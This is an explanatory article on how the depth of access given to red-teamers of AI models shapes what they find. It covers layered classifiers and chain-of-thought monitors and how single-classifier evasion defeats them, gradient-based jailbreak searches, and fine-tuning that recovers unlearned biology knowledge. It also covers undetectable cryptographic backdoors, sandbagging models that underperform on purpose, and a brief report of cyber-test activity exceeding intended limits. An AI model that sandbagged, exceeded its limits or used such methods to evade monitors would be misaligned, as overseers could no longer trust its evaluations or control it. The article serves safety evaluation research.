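# Access levels in AI red-teaming: what deeper access finds, how to set it and how to report it

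## What does "access" mean when an AI system is red-teamed?

Red-teaming an AI system means testing it by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. A tester might try to get a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen, or to trick an email assistant into leaking private messages. Developers do much of this work themselves, but also bring in external evaluators, meaning people and organisations they do not employ. The practice has roots in computer security. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, mainly to look for conventional security flaws and for inputs that fool older machine-learning models, and the team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024.

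What testers can find depends partly on what the developer lets them use. Some have only a public account. Others get a special version of the model, its internal numbers, or a desk in the developer's office. "Access" covers all of these, and the differences are easiest to see by following a single request through a working product.

### One request, from account to log

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September 2026, describes most of what happens after someone asks GPT-6 Astra to write a working attack on a flaw in a popular web browser.

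The tester's account affects what the model will do. OpenAI verifies security professionals who apply to its trusted-access programme and loosens some restrictions for those it accepts. It applies a stricter refusal setting to accounts it rates as higher risk. On OpenAI's test of writing proof-of-concept exploits (small programs that demonstrate a flaw), Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with ordinary access and 92% with the setting for vetted defenders.

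The message then goes to a classifier, a model that only sorts text into categories. OpenAI's first classifier is fast and checks whether the conversation touches on cybersecurity, or on biology and chemistry. Anything it flags goes to a slower model, which sorts the response by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, saves computation in a similar way. Its *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a lightweight probe that reads Claude's internal state on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, for about 1% extra computation.

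The model itself comes next, and it is trained to refuse requests like this one. If it starts to answer anyway, further checks apply to its output. For higher-risk uses of Astra, classifiers monitor the network's internal activity as it writes. When that activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the system holds back the reply while a separate check reviews the content, then blocks it or lets it continue. Anthropic's original output classifier scored the reply piece by piece and halted it once the score crossed a threshold, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that surveys these safeguards. The newer version evaluates the reply together with the conversation that produced it because, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains, attackers could exploit a classifier that evaluated outputs in isolation.

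Users can't see some of the monitoring. When Astra acts as an agent, using tools on someone's behalf, a monitor checks its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. OpenAI separately tracks signs of user misuse on each account. When these pass a certain threshold, it reviews the account, automatically and sometimes manually, and may restrict or ban it. OpenAI keeps the records behind those decisions internal.

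An outside tester can see almost none of this. The person who asked for the browser attack sees a refusal, a blocked reply or an answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a tester cannot study the input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. If the model complied and a single classifier caught the reply, one trick to evade that classifier would be enough to get the attack through, yet the tester's notes would look the same as if every layer had been ready to block it. A tester who does extract a working exploit may never learn whether an alarm went off an hour later.

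A developer can give red-teamers access at any of these points, and OpenAI did so at several for Astra. It gave four private red-teaming organisations a testing interface that returned feedback on blocking decisions at different stages. It gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, versions of the model to test with the production classifiers turned off. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could read the chain of thought and the company's internal safeguard policies. These are all forms of privileged access, which is any access that an ordinary user or customer does not have.

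### Four categories, and what they leave out

The usual terms for access describe how far a tester can see into the system. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, learned during training. As the model processes text, it produces intermediate values called activations. Gradients measure how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Fine-tuning is further training on examples the tester chooses.

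Casper and colleagues took three terms from software testing (black-, grey- and white-box) and coined a fourth for material outside the model.

| Access | What the tester gets | One thing it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs of the tester's own design and reads the outputs | Writing jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round refusals) by hand and seeing which work |
| Grey-box | Partial sight of the inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities of possible next words | Using those probabilities to steer an attack, even while the visible reply is still a refusal |
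| White-box | Full access to weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune | Calculating which change to a prompt most raises the chance of a harmful reply |
| Outside-the-box | Information about the system: code, documentation, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Tracing a failure to the data or the design decision behind it |

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which a tester can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. For most testing, this is as good as having the weights, and it removes much of the risk that they will be stolen.

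Outside-the-box access is separate from the other kinds of access in the table, not a level above them. A tester who has all of a model's weights still cannot inspect its training data, and even a complete set of documents does not let a tester prompt the model.

Authors also draw the lines between the categories differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which also defines numbered levels from AL1 to AL3, places fine-tuning on the tester's own data under grey-box access and reserves white-box for testers who can also rewrite the training objective. It lists seeing the classifiers' responses as grey-box too. OpenAI uses "grey-box" in much the same way for the interface it gave its four outside red-teaming organisations. The system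 card describes feedback from the safeguards but doesn't mention activations or word probabilities, which someone who had read only Casper and colleagues' examples might well expect.

None of the four categories isolates access to the systems around a deployed model (its classifiers, logs, permissions and internal tools), which can usefully be called infrastructure access. Outside-the-box access includes "deployment details", so a tester might read a description of a monitor, but testing the monitor requires attacking it and then checking the logs to see whether it fired. For example, OpenAI does not apply Astra's monitor in one of its programming interfaces, and for some requests in another it cannot connect the separate steps into one record or pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI disclosed these limits itself, but testers would need the logs to measure how much they matter, and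 white-box access to the model would not help.

In one operation, Microsoft's red team used prompts in a little-used language to discover a product's internal Python functions. It then planted instructions that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The team wrote these prompts by hand, without using gradients. The weakness was in how the product connected the model to the rest of the system. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that testers who ignore input filters, databases and cloud resources will probably miss important flaws, and that an attack on the bare model may not work against the finished product.

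### Refusals can hide ability

A tester may want to know how dangerous a model could be regardless of its safeguards. Refusals make this hard to measure, because a model that refuses a question about a toxin gets the same score as one that can't answer it.

OpenAI's results on TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions about errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, show how much refusals can lower a score. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals. Both figures exceed OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among human experts, so the adjustment did not affect whether Astra passed it. For a model closer to the threshold, a 15-point difference could. Counting refusals as ignorance can easily produce a false negative, which is a test result that shows no dangerous ability, or no failure, where one exists.

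The direct remedy is a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse harmful requests. SecureBio received one for Astra. However, a helpful-only score isn't necessarily the highest the model can achieve. On a test of predicting which animal cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.45 and the standard version 0.42. On a protein-function test, the helpful-only version did worse, scoring 0.35 against 0.40. All four scores fell below OpenAI's provisional thresholds.

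Removing refusals is one part of elicitation, the work of bringing out the most a model can do. The rest is prompting, tools, extra computation and sometimes fine-tuning, and it can take a lot of each. Elicitation access means the permissions and resources that allow a tester to do this work. When OpenAI's staff tested whether Astra could break into a hardened web browser unaided, they gave it source code, debugging tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The first working attack took 29 hours, against a build that turned out to lack some of the public release's protections. Adapting it to the public release took another 12 hours. A tester on an account with tight usage limits would probably have stopped long before then and recorded a failure.

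The term "black-box access" describes how much of a system's internals the tester can see, but doesn't specify which version of the system was tested. Charnock and colleagues list helpful-only models, and the ability to switch classifiers off, under black-box access because the tester still only sends and reads text. Two teams can therefore both report "black-box testing" of the same product when one attacked it with all the safeguards customers face and the other attacked a model with no refusals and no filters.

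### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues separate model access from time and information about the model, which evaluators also need. They divide this information into training data, deployment configurations, internal evaluations and safety mitigations.

Knowing what a model has already been exposed to can change how an evaluator interprets its score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the score, so it built a second version using only flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did far better than its predecessor on that version. An evaluator who doesn't know roughly what a model has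 been exposed to can't build such a test and risks overestimating what the model can do.

Time is the simplest of the three and often the scarcest. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues, who argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build their own tools or rerun failed tests. Deep model access loses much of its value under such limits, because a team with five days and full access to gradients may spend most of that time getting its software to run.

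### Three questions a test may answer

How much access is enough depends on what the test is for, and discussions of red-teaming regularly run three purposes together.

One purpose of red-teaming is to learn what the model can do. Safeguards get in the way of this, so testers want them lowered or removed. OpenAI (2026) said in August, after two outside partners reported incidents in which model activity had gone beyond the intended limits of their cyber tests, that some of these evaluations deliberately lower safeguards to measure underlying capability and do not show how the public product ordinarily behaves.

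Another purpose of red-teaming is to learn whether the safeguards hold against outsiders. For this, the safeguards must be on and configured as they are for customers. OpenAI's jailbreak evaluations of Astra test the main model without the production safeguards, and the company says they therefore measure one layer. A test of the safeguards can still involve privileged access, since a tester who sees which stage blocked an attack can improve the next attempt faster than a real attacker could.

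SecureBio's work on Astra shows how much these two answers can differ. When asked to reproduce biological AI models from published papers, the helpful-only checkpoint reached 83% of the published performance. The safeguarded configuration refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. It would be wrong to quote the first result as a description of what the public can get from Astra, or to take the second as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

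The remaining purpose is to learn whether the developer's internal systems and practices are sound. Companies use their newest models in-house, often before release, and an agent can misbehave there without ever passing through a customer's account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of this risk with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR staff have since gone to work inside Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's list of what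 those assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation: model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible. Most of this access has nothing to do with prompting a model, and jailbreak tests alone would not show whether anyone at the company reads its monitoring alerts.

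## Why would deeper access reveal failures that outside testing misses?

The simplest way to test a model is to prompt it many times and count the failures. Anyone with an account can do that, and it works well for common failures. Rare ones take many more prompts to find. Others never turn up because the tester isn't using the right inputs, or because another part of the product hides them. Deeper access helps with each of these problems in a different way.

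### What a run of clean trials rules out

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent of each other. The chance that one trial comes out clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n in a row do is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean trials can ask how large p could be before such a run became implausible. Statisticians usually draw that line at 5%, which gives:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

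Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A model that fails once in every hundred conversations would still pass a 300-prompt test about one time in twenty. At the same confidence level, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Charnock and colleagues point out that usage limits on commercial accounts may prevent outside evaluators from running enough trials to get a statistically significant result.

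Rates this low matter because so many people use these systems. If a model answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, it will produce one such reply a day on average. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about events that testers have almost no chance of observing before release.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a small sample can miss. They put 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five openly available models that had been through safety training. When they took one answer per request, with the model choosing its most probable next word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. They then sampled 10,000 answers per request with the usual randomness, and Llama gave at least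 one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so one answer per request would not have shown the difference between the two models. All five models are small by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a frontier model would do.

The bound holds only for inputs like the ones the tester sampled, which is a worse weakness than its cost. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick anyone. They estimated that Phi-4 would answer one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully about once in a million tries, but would answer one rewording of it harmfully 19% of the time. Someone who put the original question to Phi-4 10,000 times would almost certainly see no failures and could report a bound of 0.03%. That bound would be correct for the original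 wording but far too low for the rewording, and an attacker will use whichever wording works.

### Measuring an output without waiting for it

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. A tester with grey-box access may see these probabilities, while an ordinary user sees only the chosen tokens.

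The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(output) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

If a model gives each token in a ten-token forbidden sentence a probability of 0.2, given the tokens before it, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. A tester who can only sample would need about 10 million replies, on average, to see it once. A tester with access to the probabilities can run the sentence through the model once and multiply the ten values. This requires an interface that returns probabilities for tokens the tester supplies. A list of the five most likely next tokens isn't enough if the forbidden one ranks sixth.

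Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast failures beyond the size of their test. They wrote a target sentence containing harmful instructions for each of 19 dangerous substances, then calculated how likely each of many prompts was to produce it. The highest probabilities in a set of prompts rise as the set grows, and after a suitable transformation they follow roughly a straight line. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest-scoring prompts in a small set and extended it. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is imprecise, but 900 clean trials alone would only have given an upper bound on the risk of about 1 in 300. The forecasts share that bound's main weakness, which is the assumption that future prompts resemble the tested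 ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt.

The product also gives the probability of only one exact target sentence, whereas a tester usually cares about a whole class of behaviour, such as giving usable instructions for making a toxic gas. Jones and colleagues note that their target for chlorine gas misses a sentence that gives the same instructions with the ingredients in a different order. To get the probability of the class, a tester would have to add up the probabilities of every harmful reply. This is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible replies of 50 tokens. The probability of the target sentence is therefore only a lower limit on the probability of harm.

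Angell and colleagues estimate the whole class by a method called importance sampling. They add a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, which makes it more willing to comply, and sample from this altered version. They then correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful reply:

weight = P(reply from the original model) ÷ P(reply from the altered model)

If the original model would write a particular failing reply once in 10,000 tries and the model with altered activations writes it half the time, each appearance counts as 0.0002 of a failure. Averaging these weights over all the samples estimates the original model's failure rate. The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure a rate of about 1 in 10,000. Altering the activations requires the model's weights, so an outside tester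 can't do it on a closed model.

Importance sampling can also fail without visible signs. Suppose a model fails in two ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The altered version produces one failure in half its replies and the other only once in a million. In 500 samples, the tester will almost certainly see only the common one and report a rate of 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. If the other appears once, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 20%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model instead of an altered one. It uses the model's internal representations to identify partial replies that seem likely to end in failure, and generates more continuations from those.

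All of these estimates rely on a judge, usually another language model, to classify which replies are harmful. The mathematics cannot correct for failures the judge misses.

### Searching with gradients and activations

A red-teamer often doesn't need to know the failure rate, because one prompt that reliably breaks the safeguards is enough to show a problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". Gradients mainly help red-teamers find failures.

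When a model refuses a harmful request, a tester can add 20 tokens of any kind to the end of the request to try to change the response. The tester picks a target reply, such as one that opens by agreeing to help, and searches for tokens that make it more likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are a million ways to change one of the 20. A black-box tester would have to run the model on each variant to see its effect. With white-box access, a single gradient calculation roughly estimates the effects of all million changes. The tester then runs the model on the most promising few hundred, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

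Casper and colleagues report that such searches tend to produce prompts that look like gibberish to people. Human red-teamers would hardly ever write these prompts, and automated black-box searches often produce natural-sounding language, so a programme that used only those two methods would probably miss the failures that gibberish prompts trigger.

Outside testers who lack a closed model's gradients can search for an attack prompt on an openly available model, then try it on the closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way, which suggests that testers don't always need the target's own gradients. But when a borrowed attack fails, an outside tester can't tell whether the target is robust or the attack just didn't transfer. Someone with the target's gradients can keep adjusting the prompt to find out.

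Text is awkward to search because a token can't change by a small amount, as a pixel can. Activations vary smoothly, so a tester who can alter them can use gradients on them directly. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures, including backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on a planted behaviour) and deception, may be easier to find this way than by searching possible prompts. But there may be no prompt that puts the model into the altered state, in which case the tester has found a failure that no user could cause.

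Jones and colleagues describe two errors that affect any such search. An optimiser can find failures too rare to come up in practice. It can also miss real ones, because it searched the wrong kind of input or got stuck on a mediocre solution. An unsuccessful gradient search is better evidence of safety than a few unsuccessful hours of manual prompting, but there is no equivalent of 3/n for converting that evidence into a bound on the failure rate.

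### Fine-tuning to bring out hidden ability

Refusals can hide a model's ability, but a more troubling possibility is sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability on a test. Repeating the question helps little if the model holds back every time.

A tester can check for hidden ability by fine-tuning the model on some of the test questions with correct answers, then testing it on questions left out of the training. If its score on the left-out questions jumps after a small amount of training, the model very likely already had the knowledge. A few dozen worked answers about laboratory protocols might change how willing a model is to answer properly, but they contain too little information to teach it the field. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

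The tester needs to be able to train on data they choose, because a fine-tuning service that screens out harmful examples would remove data the test needs. Fine-tuning also depends on code and settings that can take weeks or months to get right. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers share these documents with auditors, which would make model access more useful.

A jump in the score can mislead if the training set is large, since the model may have learned the skill during the test. Testers can check this by giving the same training to a comparable model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill. A flat score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have used bad settings or too few examples. For tasks at the edge of human knowledge, there may be no correct answers to train on.

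Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the result doesn't describe what a customer would get from a chat window. It is directly relevant to what people could do with the model if its weights leaked, or if the developer published them or sold fine-tuning as a service. For a closed model where none of these apply, the fine-tuned score is better read as an estimate of what the model could do if its refusals failed.

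### Testing one layer at a time

An outside tester sees only the combined result of the model's refusals and the classifier that checks its replies, so two very different products can look the same. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the model complies with | 50% | 1% |
| Harmful replies the classifier misses | 0.1% | 5% |
| Attacks that get past both | 0.05% | 0.05% |
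| Attacks that succeed once someone can evade the classifier | 50% | 1% |

Both products let through 1 attack in 2,000. Someone who tried 1,000 attacks on either would more likely than not see none succeed. But Product A relies almost completely on its classifier. If an attacker discovers that the classifier can't read replies in a certain code, half of all attacks on Product A will work, compared with 1 in 100 on Product B.

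A tester who can switch the classifier off will find this out quickly, because a hundred attacks should produce about 50 harmful replies from Product A's bare model and about one from Product B's. To test the classifier separately, the tester feeds it harmful replies, which a helpful-only model can supply, and counts how many it misses. The tester has to reproduce the classifier's normal working conditions, which for Anthropic's newer classifier means supplying the conversation behind each reply. Charnock and colleagues list the ability to test classifiers apart from the model under white-box access.

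Testing each layer separately can't replace testing the whole product. Multiplying the two failure rates in the table assumes that the layers fail independently, and they may not. In Product B, the classifier might also miss all of the 1% of attacks that get past the model, perhaps because both handle an unusual language badly. Then 1% of attacks would get through, which is 20 times the figure in the table. Testers can only find out whether this happens by attacking the whole product.

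### What full access cannot rule out

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testers cannot feasibly certify some models as free of hidden flaws, even with extensive access and effort, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

In one example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With this key, the company can change a few insignificant digits of any application so that the classifier approves the loan.

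Goldwasser and colleagues first show how to hide such a backdoor from a black-box tester, using digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce a signature that matches a given message, but anyone can check the match with a public key. The dishonest trainer builds a signature checker into the classifier, which treats part of every input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. When the two match, the checker controls the output. This works for any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. A tester limited to queries cannot feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the honest one. Even millions of random trials would have a negligible chance of including a valid signature.

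A white-box tester might notice the checker in the network, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise it. Deeper access would help here, although even this tester could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

Their white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with these random weights. The weights look ordinary but contain a hidden direction, and shifting any input in that direction flips the classifier's decision. An efficient tester with all the weights and training data still can't tell the tampered network from a clean one. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to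 solve, and newer forms of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers depend on similar problems. A related construction for another simple network relies on a different hardness assumption.

Both proofs concern classifiers. Language models have many layers, all of which developers train, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the white-box backdoor would survive further training. The result rules out any general claim that full access is always enough, but it doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor in a current language model by this method. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) suggests that evaluators can use gradient patterns to find stealthy tampering without seeing the training code. That may well work on cruder backdoors, but it can't work on every one.

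How well a backdoor is protected against a white-box defender depends heavily on how it got into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who can only add labelled examples to the training data can't get the same protection against a white-box defender who has representative examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor. The attacker's training procedure turns labelled examples into a model that recognises triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get their own recogniser. If the trigger rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it's also too hard for the attacker to install.

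Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One trigger rule depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models learned to recognise it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85–93%. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both the attacker's models and the defender's reconstructions stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

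Getting the examples is hard for a red-teamer, because white-box access doesn't come with a list of triggers. In a separate experiment, Kaneko used an existing method to guess likely triggers from the model itself. The guesses were good enough for reconstruction when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, but not in most runs with ten. His proof also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists.

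Kaneko's result is reassuring about outsiders who plant poisoned text for a developer to collect, but much less so about an insider who can edit the weights. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Andis Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. An evaluator worried about an insider would need evidence about how the developer produced the weights, including who could change them and where the random numbers came from, and inspecting the finished model can't supply that evidence.

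Most models presumably contain no cryptographic backdoor, but with any model an evaluator can record every activation and still not know what the numbers mean. Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because biologists can usually recognise what they see through a microscope. Casper and colleagues accept that researchers have thoroughly explained only how networks perform some simple tasks, and that doing the same at scale remains an open problem.

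Partial interpretation can still be useful. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to its users' politics. A black-box tester can compare answers given to self-described conservatives and liberals, but can't rule out that an untried question would show a difference. A white-box tester can train a small classifier, called a probe, to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If no probe could do so, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way. In practice, a failed probe may only mean that the model stores the information in a form the probe can't detect. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model acts on it. To check that, the evaluator can erase the information from the activations and see whether the answers change, which Tlaie and Farrell list as concept erasure. This works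 only for concepts the evaluator has thought to look for.

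## What do experiments find when testers get more or less access to the same model?

To compare levels of access fairly, researchers need to know which flaws a model has. Nobody knows that for a commercial model, so they usually plant a flaw in a model and give testers different tools to look for it. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

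In experiments so far, whether deeper access helps depends on the task. Fine-tuning often recovers suppressed knowledge that prompting misses. But when testers are looking for an unwanted behavior that nobody has described to them, tools that read the model's activations have often done worse than systematic prompting.

### Recovering suppressed knowledge

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared attacks on a model's inputs with attacks that alter the model itself. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model made by Meta, and applied eight unlearning methods, each meant to train away knowledge of biology that someone could misuse to cause harm. They saved the model at eight points during training with each method and added one public model, which gave them 65 models to attack.

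The researchers ran 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and six changed the activations or the weights, for example by fine-tuning. They measured success by how much the model's score rose on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores about 25%. The table gives scores for the original model and for the best version from three of the unlearning methods.

| Model | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model itself |
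|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning on at most 128 examples, in 16 steps or fewer, recovered more than 30 percentage points on every method that left the model usable. On six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 points, so the knowledge must still have been there. The method in the last row held up better, but its model often struggled to write fluently. Someone who tried only prompts on the rerouted model would have reported 28% and probably concluded that the knowledge was gone.

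The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. In a stricter test by Che and colleagues, co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, attacked the models with a prompt method they had kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat that method on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuned score is therefore a fairly cautious estimate of what an unforeseen prompt could bring out, but the five exceptions show that a prompt can exceed it.

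The gap between 28% and 66% is hard to interpret for a closed model, because there may be no prompt that recovers the knowledge. Che and colleagues tested whether attacks on the model help to predict the worst that prompts can do. Using four attack results as predictors, they got a correlation of 0.77 from prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when they could also include attacks on the model, a modest improvement.

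Two of the five prompt attacks used gradients, which outside testers of a closed model don't have, so the experiment probably understates the difference between an ordinary account and full access. Its main weakness is that every model was derived from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. A repeat on nine models, using jailbreaks instead of biology questions, also favoured fine-tuning, but those models came from the same Llama too.

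*The Elicitation Game*, by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), used two types of models built to hide an ability. Password-locked models answer properly only when the prompt contains a secret string. Circuit-broken models suppress the ability in a different way. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), this work and an earlier study found that fine-tuning on a few examples effectively recovers what a password-locked model hides.

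A later experiment on the same two types of model complicates that finding. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several ways of recovering the hidden ability. One was prefilling, in which the tester writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Another put five worked examples in the prompt. Their own method, which needs the weights, compares the model's activations when it answers honestly and when it underperforms, finds the components whose activity changes most, and trains small adjustments to those components only. The figures are accuracy after each method, and "base" and "instruct" are two versions of a Mistral model.

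| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Lighter fine-tuning (LoRA) | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Adjusting selected components | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

On the password-locked models, both prompt methods beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. The 28% in the table is an average of five runs with a spread of 17 points either way, so a tester with time for only one run could have reached a very different conclusion. Niyigaba and colleagues were testing their own method, not checking Hofstätter's figures, and the poor fine-tuning results may partly reflect their setup.

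In the same paper, the order mostly reversed for models that were instructed to underperform. On a general-knowledge test, fine-tuning did better than either prompt method on three of the four models. One of them, Mistral-24B, reached 68% with fine-tuning and 31% with prefilling. The fourth, Qwen3-32B, reached 73% with five examples in the prompt and 64% with full fine-tuning. A tester who doesn't know why a model is underperforming can't tell in advance which method will work, which is a reason to want both.

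### Telling deliberate failure from weakness

In these experiments, the researchers knew the ability was there. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a contest between two teams of three or four people to see whether testers could work that out for themselves.

The red team prepared five models. Two, code-named Cedar and Oak, scored below their ability unless the input contained a trigger. The red team built both from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and trained them to copy the answers of a much smaller Llama, so their mistakes looked like those of a weak model. Cedar underperformed on most kinds of test and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. One overused double negatives, and the other sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning.

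The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but it couldn't train the models or use gradients. It classified one model in five correctly. It rated each of the three honest models as more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

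In the second phase, the blue team got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. It had time to train four of the five models, each time on a single correct solution to a test question, and checked whether accuracy on the whole test jumped. Cedar's accuracy did, and the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also became less suspicious of one honest model, just enough for that answer to count as correct. But it ran out of time to train any model on the hacking exercises, the only tasks on which Oak was sandbagging. Its estimate for Oak fell from 93% to 49%, which made its only correct answer from the first phase wrong. The team finished with two correct answers out of five.

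The team would have caught Oak with fine-tuning access if they had had time to use it. After the contest, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one solved hacking exercise, and its score on those exercises rose by about 35 points. Training on other kinds of question didn't help with Oak, although it did with Cedar. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't raise any model's scores, although it had worked for earlier researchers, including Hofstätter and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the earlier training examples were closer to the tests.

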